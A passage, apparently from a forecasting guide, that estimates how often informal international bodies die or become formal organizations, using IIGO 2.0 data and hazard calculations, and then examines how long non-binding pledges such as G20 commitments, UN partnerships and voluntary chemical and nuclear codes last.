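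Multiplying yearly survival shares in this way produces a Kaplan–Meier curve, which plots the proportion still surviving at each age. Debre and Dijkstra use one for formal organizations, as do von Borzyskowski and Vabulas in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* The curve requires a start and end date for every case. A forecaster who has only totals can use a simpler method based on **exposure**, the total number of years that the bodies existed while under observation. Ten bodies observed for 20 years each give 200 years of exposure. The hazard is the number of events divided by the exposure, so three deaths in those 200 years would mean a hazard of 1.5 percent a year. Bodies that still exist add to the exposure but not to the deaths, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess how long they will last.

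An informal body can also harden, and once it has hardened it can no longer die as an informal body. The forecast therefore has to let the fates compete. Call the hazard of one outcome h_k, and the sum of the hazards of all outcomes h. If the hazards stay constant, the chance that nothing has happened after t years is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. The chance that something has happened is 1 − e^(−ht), and a share h_k/h of those events will be of kind k. Multiplying the two gives the formula:

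> Chance of outcome k within t years = (h_k / h) × (1 − e^(−ht))

### A worked example for informal bodies

Vabulas and Snidal report how many bodies had each outcome and the average age of the 94 that remained informal. They do not report how long the others lasted on average, so the example below assumes 20 years for bodies that became formal and 10 for bodies that ended.

| Fate by 2017 | Bodies | Average years as an informal body | Exposure in years |
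|---|---|---|---|
| Still informal | 94 | 19 (reported) | 1,786 |
| Hardened | 36 | 20 (assumed) | 720 |
| Died | 19 | 10 (assumed) | 190 |
| Total | 149 | | 2,696 |

Deaths ran at 19 / 2,696, or 0.7 percent a year, and hardening at 36 / 2,696, or 1.3 percent a year, for a total hazard of 2.04 percent a year. The chance that a body dies or hardens within ten years is therefore 1 − e^(−0.204), or 18.5 percent. Deaths are 19 of the 55 events, so about 6 percent of bodies die within ten years, about 12 percent harden, and the remaining 82 percent are still informal. Within five years, about 3 percent die and 6 percent harden.

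Multiplying the yearly death rate by ten would have given 7 percent, which is close enough. The shortcut is less accurate over longer periods. Over 30 years it gives 21 percent, while the formula gives 16 percent because it accounts for the many bodies that would have hardened before they could die.

The 20 years assumed for bodies that hardened comes from Vabulas and Snidal's remark that full formalization takes more than 20 years on average. But only 11 of the 36 gained both a treaty and a secretariat, and one of those, the Inter-American System of States, took 122 years. The other ten probably averaged nearer ten years than 20. The ten years assumed for bodies that ended is a guess. By comparison, formal organizations that ended had lasted 23 years on average.

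The published totals also have no separate row for bodies that another institution absorbed. Vabulas and Snidal mention such cases, so they must have counted them under one of the other fates. A forecaster therefore can't calculate a yearly rate of absorption from the totals.

The dated records in the spreadsheet that accompanies the article make these assumptions unnecessary. A reader with the file can subtract the start year from the end year for each body, using 2017 as the end year for those still informal, and add up the results to get the total exposure. The end date may read "UK", for unknown, for a few bodies that ended. For these, it is best to calculate the exposure with both the earliest and the latest plausible dates. The file would also allow a separate hazard estimate for each age, which the totals do not.

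### How far the estimate could be wrong

Nineteen deaths is a small count, so chance alone could have produced noticeably more or fewer. The Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare and independent events, gives a 95 percent interval of about 11 to 30 deaths. The death rate could therefore be from 0.4 to 1.1 percent a year, and the ten-year chance of death from 4 to 10 percent. For the 36 bodies that hardened, the same method gives a ten-year chance of hardening of 9 to 16 percent.

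That interval covers only chance variation. The ten-year rule for inactivity also biases the estimated hazard downward. A body that quietly stopped meeting in 2009 still counted as active in 2017, so it added eight idle years to the exposure and was not recorded as an ending.

One remedy is to stop counting in 2007, the last year for which the ten-year rule could detect a silent ending. The 94 surviving bodies account for at most 940 years of exposure after 2007, and removing those leaves about 1,750 years. If all 19 deaths had happened by 2007, the hazard was about 1.1 percent a year. The hazard was lower if some of the deaths came later, which is possible because institutional histories sometimes give an exact date.

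The five-year rule provides another check on the worked example's average of 0.7 percent a year. It counts eight more bodies as dead, most of which probably last met between 2007 and 2012. If about 90 informal bodies existed in those years, eight deaths in about 450 body-years would mean a hazard of 1.8 percent a year, more than twice that average. Some of the eight may have resumed meeting since, so 1.8 percent is probably too high, but it suggests that 0.7 percent is too low for recent years.

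The table below shows how the results change with each assumption. The last row adds the 20 unrecorded, short-lived bodies suggested earlier as a test for missing cases, and assumes that each lasted three years.

| Assumption | Deaths per year | Die within ten years | Harden within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.7% | 6% | 12% |
| Shorter lives (10 years if hardened, 5 if dead) | 0.8% | 8% | 14% |
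| Longer lives (30 years if hardened, 20 if dead) | 0.6% | 5% | 10% |
| Five years of inactivity count as death | 1.0% | 9% | 12% |
| Years after 2007 left out | 1.1% | 10% | 12% |
| 20 unrecorded early deaths added | 1.4% | 12% | 11% |

The assumed lifespans affect the death rate less than the number of deaths does. Doubling or halving the assumed lifespans of the defunct bodies changes the exposure by only a few percent, while adding each missed death would raise the death rate by about 5 percent. The estimate for hardening barely changes.

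Most plausible corrections raise the death rate. Combining the five-year rule with the 20 unrecorded deaths gives 15 percent over ten years. A single starting figure for an informal body should therefore be closer to 10 percent than to 6, though a range of 5 to 15 percent reflects the uncertainty better than either number.

### Do informal bodies outlast formal organizations?

The raw figures seem to support Vabulas and Snidal's description of informal bodies as "remarkably durable", but two adjustments remove most of the difference between informal bodies and formal organizations. Before these adjustments, only 13 percent of informal bodies had ended, compared with 39 percent of the 561 formal organizations on the corrected list.

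The first is to count, on both sides, only endings without a successor. This reduces the formal figure to about 20 percent (110 of 561).

The second adjustment accounts for age by dividing deaths by years of exposure. Debre and Dijkstra recorded 36 deaths in their sample, and their statistical models cover at most 4,829 years of organizational life, which implies a hazard of about 0.7 percent a year. The true figure may be slightly lower, because such models leave out years with missing data. In the larger Correlates of War dataset, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that an organization died without a successor in 0.7 percent of the yearly records. That figure is probably a little high too, because a record before 1965 can stand for five years, according to the file's guide.

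A rough calculation from the list of 561 organizations gives a similar answer. The 218 that ended had lasted 23 years on average, or about 5,000 years in total. Assuming the 343 survivors were 40 years old on average, they add about 13,700 years. The 110 deaths over these 18,700 years amount to 0.6 percent a year.

Another fair test is to compare organizations at the same age. Of the 561 formal organizations, 47 (8.4 percent) ended within ten years of their founding, with or without a successor. Censoring hardly affects this figure, because the youngest organizations on the list date from 2005 and the list records outcomes through 2015. If early endings had successors about as often as later ones, roughly 4 percent of formal organizations ended within ten years without a successor.

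| Measure | Informal bodies | Formal organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Share that had ended, as usually quoted | 13% | 39% |
| Share that had ended without a successor | 13% | About 20% |
| Deaths without a successor per year | About 0.7% | 0.6% to 0.7% |
| Deaths without a successor within ten years | About 6% | About 4% |

The last two rows don't support the claim that informal bodies last longer. They don't show that informal bodies are more fragile either, since the interval for informal bodies runs from 4 to 10 percent before correcting for missing deaths. The formal figures need some of the same corrections, though probably smaller ones.

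Even so, the two rates are close. Informal bodies are easy to leave, but they do not appear to end much faster than formal ones, at least among those that lasted long enough to be listed. The safest course for a forecaster is not to raise or lower an estimate merely because an arrangement is informal.

### How the hazard changes with age

The worked example uses the same hazard at every age, but Debre and Dijkstra found that formal organizations were at the greatest risk in their early decades and that the hazard leveled off at around age 40. The median organization in their sample survived for about 65 years before it died, was replaced or was absorbed, which corresponds to an average hazard of about 1.1 percent a year.

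The risk of death was highest in the first 50 years and then levelled off. The risk of replacement was slightly lower over the same period but reappeared at around 80 years. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, who used the full Correlates of War list, found that organizations that had lasted a century were unlikely to die.

About half of the endings on the list of 561 organizations came within 20 years of founding. This is weaker evidence than it appears that the yearly risk of ending falls with age. Every organization starts young and only a few have reached 80, so most endings would come at young ages even if the yearly risk never changed.

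The hazard was higher in the organizations' second decade than in their first. In their first ten years, 47 of the 561 organizations ended, a hazard of about 0.9 percent a year. In their second ten years, about 64 of the remaining 514 ended, or about 1.3 percent a year. Governments may give a new organization time to prove itself, or may need several years to agree on closing it. The survival curve for the full list falls fairly quickly for about 30 years, then flattens, and is stable by about year 50.

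The average hazard can fall with age even if no organization grows stronger. If half of all new organizations have a hazard of 4 percent a year, the other half have 0.5 percent, and neither rate changes, the average begins at 2.25 percent. After 40 years most of the high-hazard organizations are gone, and the average among the survivors is about 1.2 percent. Age is still useful for prediction, because an organization that has survived for 40 years is probably in the low-hazard group, but keeping a weak arrangement alive for a few more years would not lower its hazard.

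AI arrangements are still in their first decade, and the records of formal bodies conflict on how risky that period is. Debre and Dijkstra's sample suggests a higher death rate than average, while the larger list suggests that the rate peaks later. The totals for informal bodies do not separate young from old. A reasonable test is to double the death rate in the worked example for the first ten years, which raises the chance of death from 6 to 12 percent. Adding the 20 unrecorded early deaths gave the same result, and applying both corrections would count the risk of dying young twice.

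The totals don't support forecasts of the distant future either. At a constant death rate of 0.7 percent a year, and with no hardening, half of all informal bodies would still exist after 98 years. Only three bodies on the list began in the nineteenth century, so there is too little evidence to test that. The formula is reasonable for forecasts of five or ten years but becomes guesswork beyond about 30.

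### Good and bad decades

The historical period affects the hazard more than age does. The table below uses the list of 561 formal organizations. For each decade, it shows the share of organizations existing during that decade that ended before the decade was over, with or without a successor. The last column converts each share into a yearly hazard.

| Decade | Share that ended | Yearly hazard |
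|---|---|---|
| 1910s | 19% | 2.1% |
| 1930s | 25% | 2.9% |
| 1940s | 29% | 3.4% |
| 1980s | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1990s | 18% | 2.0% |

Compared with the 1980s, an organization was about four times as likely to end in a given year of the 1990s, and nearly seven times as likely in the 1940s. The decades with high rates coincided with the two world wars, the Great Depression and the end of the Cold War. Some organizations that ended in the 1940s were replaced by parts of the new United Nations system, so the rise in endings without a successor was smaller.

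The effects of a shock can take years to appear. Of the 47 formal organizations that existed on the eve of the First World War, about a third had ended by 1929, and roughly half of those that ended had survived the war itself. A forecaster should therefore wait before lowering the hazard for an arrangement that has come through a crisis.

The record for informal bodies covers much less history. The average body still informal in 2017 began around 1998, so most of the exposure in the worked example comes from the decades after the Cold War and almost none from a world war. The 0.7 percent rate therefore reflects a fairly calm period and is weak evidence of how informal bodies would fare in a major conflict.

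The datasets stop between 2010 and 2017, so it is hard to tell which kind of decade this is. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 488 exits by member states since 1914 and describe recently announced withdrawals from dozens of international bodies. This suggests a period of strain, but their earlier work found that only a small share of withdrawals came before the death of an organization.

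Conflict can also create informal bodies. *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance* (Biedermann and Stephen) describes how the Ukraine Defence Contact Group brought together 57 states and the European Union in April 2022, after Russia's veto had paralysed the UN Security Council. The paper also cites estimates that more than 200 informal bodies are now active. Part of the increase in the count since 2017 may come from broader definitions, but governments seem to be founding informal bodies faster than they abandon them. So the worst decades for formal organizations may not be as bad for informal ones.

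### When arrangements end together

If arrangements end much more often in some decades than in others, their endings are correlated. One war or one breakdown in relations between major powers can end several at once. This affects a forecast in three ways.

First, the interval around the death rate should be wider, because the Poisson interval assumes the 19 deaths were independent. If they came from about ten separate shocks, the interval for the yearly rate widens from 0.4–1.1 percent to about 0.3–1.3 percent. The ten-year chance of death then runs from 3 to 11 percent, again before any correction for missing deaths.

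Second, the forecast should average over good and bad decades. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the next decade will be like the 1980s, with 5 percent of organizations ending, and a 25 percent chance that it will be like the 1990s, with 18 percent ending. The chance that any one organization will end is then 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 18, or about 8 percent. These figures come from formal organizations and include endings with successors, so they illustrate the method and are not an estimate for informal bodies.

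Third, averaging is not enough for a forecast about several arrangements, because shared conditions make both extremes more likely. Ten arrangements might each have an 8 percent chance of ending within the decade, for example. If they end independently of one another, the chance that four or more end is about 0.6 percent, and the chance that none end is 42 percent. If they all face the same good or bad decade, those chances rise to about 2.3 percent and 48 percent.

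News about one arrangement should then change the forecast for the others. In this example, when one arrangement ends, the probability of a bad decade rises from 25 to about 55 percent, and the chance that any other arrangement will end rises from 8 to 12 percent. Several AI arrangements depend on the same few governments, so a forecaster should use the same set of scenarios for the decade with every arrangement on the list.

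## How often informal bodies become formal ones

By 2017, 36 of the 149 bodies in IIGO 2.0 had become more formal. Vabulas and Snidal report what each of them gained. The last column below divides the worked example's 12 percent chance of becoming more formal within ten years among those gains, in the same proportions as in the 36 cases.

| What the body gained | Bodies | Share of all 149 | Chance within ten years |
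|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent secretariat only | 21 | 14% | 7% |
| A treaty and a secretariat | 11 | 7% | 4% |
| A treaty only | 4 | 3% | 1% |
| Total | 36 | 24% | 12% |

Of the bodies studied, 32 gained a secretariat and 15 gained a treaty, so a forecaster should decide whether a question is about a secretariat or a treaty. The chance of a treaty within ten years is about 5 percent, and that estimate is probably too high. In the worked example, a body counts as formal from its first step toward formality, even though a treaty can come decades after a secretariat.

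Secretariats are probably more common than treaties because they are easier to agree on. Ministers can often set up a secretariat by a decision at a meeting, followed by an agreement with the host country, while every member state normally has to ratify a treaty.

### How long hardening takes

The 11 bodies that gained both a treaty and a secretariat took over 20 years on average, but two slow cases account for much of that. The Inter-American System of States took 122 years to become the Organization of American States (OAS), and the Imperial Conference, where Britain met its self-governing dominions, took 34 years to become the Commonwealth. If the average for all 11 was between 20 and 25 years, the other nine averaged between 7 and 13 years.

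The OAS figure also depends on a debatable starting date. The organization's charter dates from 1948, so a figure of 122 years implies a start in 1826, when Simón Bolívar convened a congress of the new American republics in Panama. Counting instead from 1889, when the regular series of Pan-American conferences began, gives 59 years and lowers the average for all 11 bodies by almost six years.

Censoring makes the average too low, however. A body founded in 1998 had only 19 years to formalize before the data ended, so the completed cases can't include any recent body that will take 30 years. If a young body fully formalizes at all, 10 to 20 years is a reasonable guess at how long it would take.

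### Secretariat first, treaty first, or absorption

The Arctic Council is a well-documented case of a body whose first step toward becoming formal was gaining a secretariat. Eight governments signed its founding declaration in Ottawa in 1996, and for years the country in the chair provided administrative support. The Council had a temporary secretariat from 2006 to 2013. According to the Council's own history, the secretariat's value "quickly became evident". Ministers agreed in Nuuk, Greenland, in 2011 to make it permanent, and the permanent office opened in Tromsø, Norway, in June 2013, almost 17 years after the declaration. Jóhannesson (2016), its first director, gives these dates in *The Establishment and Progress of the Standing Arctic Council Secretariat*. Three years after opening, the office had 13 staff from seven of the eight member states.

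In IIGO 2.0, Vabulas and Snidal count a secretariat as hardening if it has an office with a permanent address, or permanent staff whom the body hires itself instead of borrowing them from its members. A temporary secretariat doesn't count, and neither does a renewable service agreement with another organization. A forecaster who sees a temporary office should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of hardening but not record it as having happened.

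The finance ministers of the countries adopting the euro began meeting as the Eurogroup in 1998, and the European Union's Lisbon Treaty gave their meetings a legal basis in 2009. The treaty changed little about how the group works. The relevant protocol says that the ministers "shall meet informally", and the group still had no secretariat of its own.

The Shanghai Five developed into a formal organization with a charter and a secretariat. The presidents of China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan began holding annual summits in 1996. Vabulas and Snidal explain that informality suited the group because border disputes and other differences prevented deeper commitments, and they credit the group with settling the border disputes. In 2001 the five countries and Uzbekistan founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. Its charter entered into force in 2003, and its secretariat opened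 in Beijing a few months later, in 2004. Informal cooperation may have made a formal organization possible by settling the border disputes, but the five governments' growing shared interest in fighting terrorism could also explain the change.

An informal body that is absorbed into a formal structure can end up with much more influence or with none. The European Council, the summit of European Community leaders, met informally for more than a dozen years from the mid-1970s before its members wrote it into the Community's treaties. It now sets the European Union's overall political direction. The Conference of Ambassadors met in Paris from 1920 to 1931, then was absorbed into the League of Nations and ceased to exist as a separate body. The OECD absorbed the Global Partnership on AI in 2024.

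Governments can also respond to a crisis by strengthening a body without giving it a treaty. The G7 set up the Financial Stability Forum in 1999 to bring financial authorities together. In April 2009, after the financial crisis, the G20 replaced it with the Financial Stability Board, which had more members and a broader mandate. The board's charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and Roger counts the board as an informal body.

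### When a treaty counts

The datasets differ on the OSCE only over whether it has a treaty. IIGO 2.0 records one, and Roger and Rowan do not. Both sides accept that it has had a secretariat since the early 1990s. OSCE officials regularly stress that the organization's founding documents are not legally binding.

The rules in IIGO 2.0 may explain the difference. Vabulas and Snidal decide whether a body is informal in the first place by checking whether a treaty established it. They decide whether it later became formal by checking whether the member states have signed a legally binding treaty, but their codebook does not require that treaty to be about the body itself. Some OSCE members, for example, are parties to a 1992 convention on settling disputes, which is binding but did not found the organization.

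The same problem affects the Arctic Council, which Vabulas and Snidal also list as having both. Its founding text is a political declaration, but the eight governments signed a binding agreement on Arctic search and rescue at the Nuuk meeting in 2011. This may be the treaty Vabulas and Snidal counted. The Shanghai Five would be even harder to classify under a broad reading, since the five presidents signed an agreement on military confidence-building along their borders at their first summit.

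The time to full formalization can also depend on which treaty is counted. Five governments founded ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, with a declaration in 1967. They opened a secretariat and brought a treaty on peaceful relations into force in 1976, but ASEAN's own charter did not take effect until 2008. Full formalization took 9 years if the 1976 treaty counts and 41 if only the charter does.

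If only treaties that found or govern the body itself count, the OSCE and the Arctic Council move from "both" to "secretariat only". That leaves nine fully formalized bodies, or 6 percent of the 149, and 13 with any treaty. The total of 36 does not change. A forecast question about a treaty should state whether a binding agreement on one narrow subject would count, because a summit series could easily produce one while remaining informal.

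### Why members hand over more authority

Researchers have studied growing delegation more closely than hardening itself, though the two overlap because states can delegate to a secretariat. *Informal organizations over time* (2024), an article in *Cooperation and Conflict*, addresses the apparent contradiction that members sometimes delegate more authority to informal organizations, even though limits on delegation are one of the main attractions of these organizations for states.

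Rodriguez Toribio (2022), in *Shades of (in)formality*, examined this kind of change in the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Using institutional documents and 21 interviews with senior participants, she followed six features of the organization over three decades:

- the range of subjects its rules cover
- how it monitors members
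- how it enforces the rules
- how new members join
- how it makes decisions
- the design of its coordinating office

The powerful members made the first two features, which are the most technical, considerably more formal. They kept the other four less formal because those affect who gains and who loses, and loose rules left them in control with less accountability. A dataset that records only whether a body has a treaty or secretariat would miss most of this change.

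Rodriguez Toribio found that powerful members accepted more formality when the range of preferences among participants changed, when an unforeseen need for technical expertise arose, or when experience showed that formality would help. These are plausible signs to look for, but a study of one organization can't show how often they are followed by more formality. Many informal bodies have probably needed more expertise at some point without becoming more formal.

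A larger statistical study covers organizations that were already formal. In *Discovering cooperation*, Lenz, Ceka and colleagues (2022) followed 41 regional organizations, each with a written constitution and at least 30 permanent staff, from 1950 to 2019. They scored delegation each year from 0 (complete control by member governments) to 1 (full independence from them). They also classified each founding agreement as *open-ended* if it set a general aim, such as an "ever closer union", or *closed-ended* if it set a specific goal, such as free trade in certain goods and services.

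| Average change since founding | Open-ended agreement | Closed-ended agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Policy areas covered, out of 25 | +8.1 | +3.1 |
| Delegation, on a scale of 0 to 1 | +0.21 | +0.07 |

Lenz and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that members of an organization with an open-ended aim can take on new subjects without renegotiating its purpose. They argue that as the subjects multiply, members delegate more because they need more help setting the agenda, gathering information and settling disputes. Mercosur, the South American trade bloc founded in 1991 with an open-ended agreement, gained a secretariat with administrative duties in 1995 and a permanent review tribunal in 2004. The North American Free Trade Agreement was closed-ended, and its members revised its institutions only once in about thirty years, and only slightly.

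The statistical results support both steps. Allowing for fixed differences between organizations, those with open-ended agreements added about one more policy area every seven years than the others. Delegation then rose as policy areas increased. But governments that intend to build a strong organization may also choose an open-ended text, in which case the text reflects their ambition and has no effect of its own. Lenz and colleagues tried to rule this out by using only the part of the difference in texts that they could predict from the founders' shared history, such as a common colonial past or earlier membership of one state. The link to growth in policy areas remained. This test works only if shared history affects later growth through the text alone, which is debatable because countries with a common past may find it easier to keep cooperating.

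Public opposition weakened the second step. In organizations made up mainly of democracies, adding about six policy areas raised delegation by 0.07 when there were no protests, but the increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero when the press reported around 30 protests a year. Delegation also grew less when members voted differently at the United Nations. Trade between members had no detectable effect.

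Outside examples can matter too. *Institutional pioneers in world politics*, a study of 34 regional organizations between 1950 and 2010, found that these organizations delegated more as the European Union itself delegated more, and when they worked closely with it. These effects were strongest in organizations with open-ended agreements.

These studies measure how formal organizations grow once they have a constitution and staff, so they can't show why an informal body becomes formal. The type of founding text may still be a useful clue. IIGO 2.0 includes only bodies with a continuing purpose, but that purpose can be narrow. By analogy with the regional organizations, a group that coordinates one list of export controls has less reason to acquire a secretariat than one whose members keep adding subjects. The studies don't measure this effect for informal bodies, so it justifies only a small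 adjustment to a forecast.

### Is informality a step toward a treaty?

Most informal bodies have not become formal organizations over the periods that most forecasts cover, although people often expect them to. By 2017, three-quarters of the bodies in IIGO 2.0 had not become more formal, and only one in ten had gained a treaty of any kind. Biedermann and Stephen describe informal bodies as filling gaps that traditional institutions leave or as helping states get around those institutions. In the second case, governments have little reason to formalize the body.

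Many of the bodies still informal in 2017 were young, so we cannot conclude that most informal bodies never become more formal. At the constant rates in the worked example, about 30 percent would become more formal within 30 years, and about 12 percent would gain a treaty in that time. Informal bodies became more formal nearly twice as often as they ended, with 36 cases against 19.

The expectation that informal bodies will become formal probably comes from well-known organizations such as the OAS, ASEAN and the Commonwealth, all of which began informally. The 94 bodies that kept meeting informally attract less attention.

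### Can hardening be reversed?

Vabulas and Snidal know of no formal organization that has become an informal body. They had some chance of noticing one, because their dataset has a field for each informal body's predecessor or successor. But the dataset does not follow bodies after they become formal, and 11 fully formalized cases are too few to rule out reversals. Even if one in ten such bodies eventually became informal again, the chance of seeing no reversals among 11 would be 31 percent.

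Smaller reversals happen occasionally. Lenz and colleagues recorded 22 declines in delegation among 1,888 yearly observations, a little over 1 percent. Only two of their 41 organizations, the Economic Community of Central African States and the physics laboratory CERN, had less delegation at the end of the period than at the start. Governments can also keep a treaty but stop using the organization it created, as members of the Arab Maghreb Union did for long periods. Forecasters looking five or ten years ahead can reasonably treat a return to informality as very unlikely, while allowing for dormancy and for the 0.6 to 0.7 percent yearly chance that a formal organization ceases to exist.

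## How long non-binding pledges and codes last

Governments seldom repeal a pledge and usually just stop mentioning it. G20 leaders promised in 2009 to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies and reaffirmed the promise every year until 2025, when their declaration left it out. *G20 Leaders Push Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability for Inclusive Growth*, a report from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, notes the omission. The leaders never repealed the promise, so the useful question for a forecaster is whether anyone still acts on it.

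### Four questions to ask about a pledge

People can act on a pledge in several ways, and these can stop at different times. A forecaster should record each one separately.

| Question | Evidence to look for | When to record a change |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text still in force? | A withdrawal notice, a replacement text or an expiry date | The date of withdrawal, replacement or expiry |
| Does anyone still report on it? | Progress reports, review meetings, or a mention in later declarations | After two missed reporting rounds |
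| Do governments still do what it asks? | Laws, budgets and outside assessments | When most of the original signatories have stopped |
| Has it become law? | A treaty on the same subject | The date of adoption and, separately, of entry into force |

The answers often differ. The fossil fuel pledge is still in force on paper, but the leaders have stopped reaffirming it and it has not become a treaty. Governments can also keep complying for years after the last progress report, because the promised behavior has become routine. If a pledge has a deadline, a forecasting question needs a separate outcome for completion, because governments that met a 2020 target and then stopped mentioning it have not abandoned it.

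Reporting is the easiest of the four to check, but many pledges don't require it. The University of Toronto's G20 Research Group found that very few of the G20's 2025 commitments require monitoring and reporting on progress. For pledges like these, a missing progress report is weak evidence that the pledge has been abandoned.

### How many pledges governments make

Nobody knows how many non-binding agreements exist, even for one country. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway made the first large count for the United States in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023). One database has over 800 joint statements and communiqués from the White House and the State Department. The other has over 2,400 formal non-binding agreements, such as memoranda of understanding between regulators, from 34 federal agencies. Many of these agreements were not public, so the three law professors filed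 23 freedom-of-information requests and sued three departments.

The collection is far from complete. The Defense Department alone identified 6,000 documents that might qualify and had released only several hundred. Even so, by 2016 the databases were starting to list more non-binding agreements per year than binding ones. Presidents also sent the Senate fewer treaties, about 23 a year under Bill Clinton and five a year under Barack Obama.

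About 65 percent of the formal agreements have a clause on termination or withdrawal, as do 84 percent of those that expressly say they are non-binding. A forecaster can therefore often find out whether an agreement between two agencies is still in force by checking whether either side has given notice.

These figures count agreements by the year governments made them, so they measure how quickly pledges accumulate but not how quickly they lapse. Most of the agreements also require little of governments. More than half provide for cooperation between regulators, and more than half provide for exchanging information. Bradley and colleagues point out that in many such cases neither side makes a large investment that it would lose if the other stopped cooperating. Even a high survival rate for these agreements would therefore be weak evidence of how long promises last when one side could gain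 by breaking them.

### Compliance in the first year

The University of Toronto's research groups on the G7 and G20 have the longest record of whether governments do what they pledge. They have published yearly reports on the G7 since 1996 and began assessing the G20 after its first summit in 2008. For each summit, analysts choose some of the leaders' commitments and score every member on each, using public sources. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The groups convert an average score S into a percentage with the formula 50 × (S + 1).

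van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, give the G7 80 percent. Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, give the G20 70 percent. These look like the share of promises that members kept, but partial compliance earns 50 percent under the formula. Counting the individual scores in the two reports gives a less flattering result.

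| Summit | Published average | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7, 2025 | 80% | 66% | 28% | 6% |
| G20, 2024 | 70% | 50% | 41% | 9% |

The scores cover only 20 of the G7's 148 commitments and 13 of the G20's 174. Wu and Kaur explain that one criterion for choosing a commitment is whether members can comply with it to some degree within a year, so slow or difficult commitments are less likely to be scored. Some of the chosen commitments are also easy to keep. All eight G7 members, including the European Union, got full marks for being "determined to enhance border management and enforcement", which many of them probably wanted to do anyway.

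Most importantly for a forecaster, the scoring stops after about a year. The G7's score fell from 96 percent for the 2023 summit to 92 percent for 2024 and 80 percent for 2025, but each figure covers a different set of new pledges, so the decline does not show that members were keeping fewer of their older ones.

The long-run compliance averages are similar. G20 leaders made 3,656 commitments between 2008 and 2024, and Kirton (2026), in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance*, reports average compliance of 71 percent over 447 assessments. The average was 81 percent for economic policy, 75 percent for digital matters and 60 percent for crime and corruption. Regional security scored 48 percent, but on a single assessment. *G7 France*, a book about the 2026 summit in Évian, gives the G7 an average of 78 percent overall and 74 percent on the 22 commitments assessed for digital technology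 and AI.

An AI pledge that asks governments to fund or promote something would probably score about 75 percent on average in its first year. Judging by the table above, that means full compliance in a little over half of cases. The scores are almost useless for promises between rivals to refrain from building or testing something, because leaders rarely make such promises at these summits.

### What partnerships had produced after five years

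Partnerships launched at the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg allow a longer test. Governments, international organizations, companies and civil society groups formed them to work on problems such as clean water and energy, and registered them with the United Nations. The registry is valuable because it includes partnerships that failed as well as those that succeeded.

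Pattberg and Widerberg (2015) report in *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* that, after more than five years, about 38 percent of the partnerships had little or no measurable output. Of the others, 42 percent were doing things not directly related to their stated goals. Altogether, 211 partnerships were inactive, had produced nothing or had drifted from their purpose.

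The article gives a sample size of 340, but its percentages fit 330 better, and Friends of Governance also gives 330. On that basis, 125 partnerships had little or no output, 86 had drifted, and 119 (36 percent) were doing what they had promised.

If every partnership had been active at the start, losing 38 percent of them in five years would mean a hazard of nearly 10 percent a year. That is roughly ten times the death rate of informal bodies. But the comparison is biased against the partnerships, because an informal body counts as alive as long as it meets, even if it produces nothing. Many partnerships probably never became active, in which case most of the losses came early and the hazard for the rest was lower.

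Few of the partnerships had the means to carry out their plans. About 30 percent seemed to have staff, 23 percent had office space and 15 percent published a budget plan. Many international pledges also lack such resources and, unlike the partnerships, most do not name a group of partners responsible for the work. The Johannesburg figures are the best available starting point for forecasts, and they suggest a chance of about one in three that a voluntary scheme will be doing what it promised five years later.

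### Two pledges that became treaties and one that did not

In the 1980s, many developing countries were importing pesticides and industrial chemicals they could not monitor. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) issued a voluntary code of conduct on pesticides in 1985, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) followed with guidelines on trade in chemicals in 1987. According to the history on the Rotterdam Convention website, the two agencies jointly introduced a voluntary prior informed consent procedure in 1989. Under this procedure, each government could decide whether to accept imports of a listed chemical, and exporting countries learned of its decision.

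The procedure became a treaty in stages. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments adopted Agenda 21, a program of action whose chapter on chemicals covered the procedure.

"The World and Japan" Database (1998) describes that chapter as a call for a legally binding agreement by 2000, but IISD's *Rotterdam Convention* mentions only "possible mandatory applications" of the voluntary rules. Accounts written after a treaty exists can make its path look more direct than it was.

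The governing councils of FAO and UNEP ordered negotiations in 1994 and 1995, talks began in 1996, and governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention in September 1998. It needed 50 ratifications and entered into force in February 2004. UNEP's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals* (1999) explains that the voluntary procedure kept running in the meantime, under rules adapted to match the treaty. The voluntary procedure ended in February 2006. A forecaster who looked only at that date would conclude that the procedure had lapsed, although it had become law.

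Rules on nuclear accidents became binding much faster. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*, voluntary advice on what a country should tell its neighbours about a release of radioactive material. Work on them had begun at an expert meeting in June 1982. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Sweden detected the fallout before the Soviet Union announced the accident.

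The IAEA's board called for a treaty on 21 May, less than four weeks after the explosion. Government experts had a draft ready for the agency's General Conference in September, according to IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The conference adopted IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) that month, and it entered into force on 27 October. A later IAEA volume prints the guidelines alongside the working drafts of the treaty, so the negotiators probably drew on the guidelines. Doing so may have saved time, but governments more likely wanted a treaty because of the accident.

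Forest agreements are the standard example of pledges that stayed voluntary. Several rich countries wanted a forest treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit, but developing countries, notably Malaysia and India, objected to outside control over their resources. Governments settled for a statement of principles with "non-legally binding" in its title. They have held forest talks at the UN ever since, and the General Assembly adopted another non-binding forest agreement in 2007, but there is still no general treaty on forests.

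| Subject | Voluntary text | Treaty adopted | In force | Time from voluntary text to adoption |
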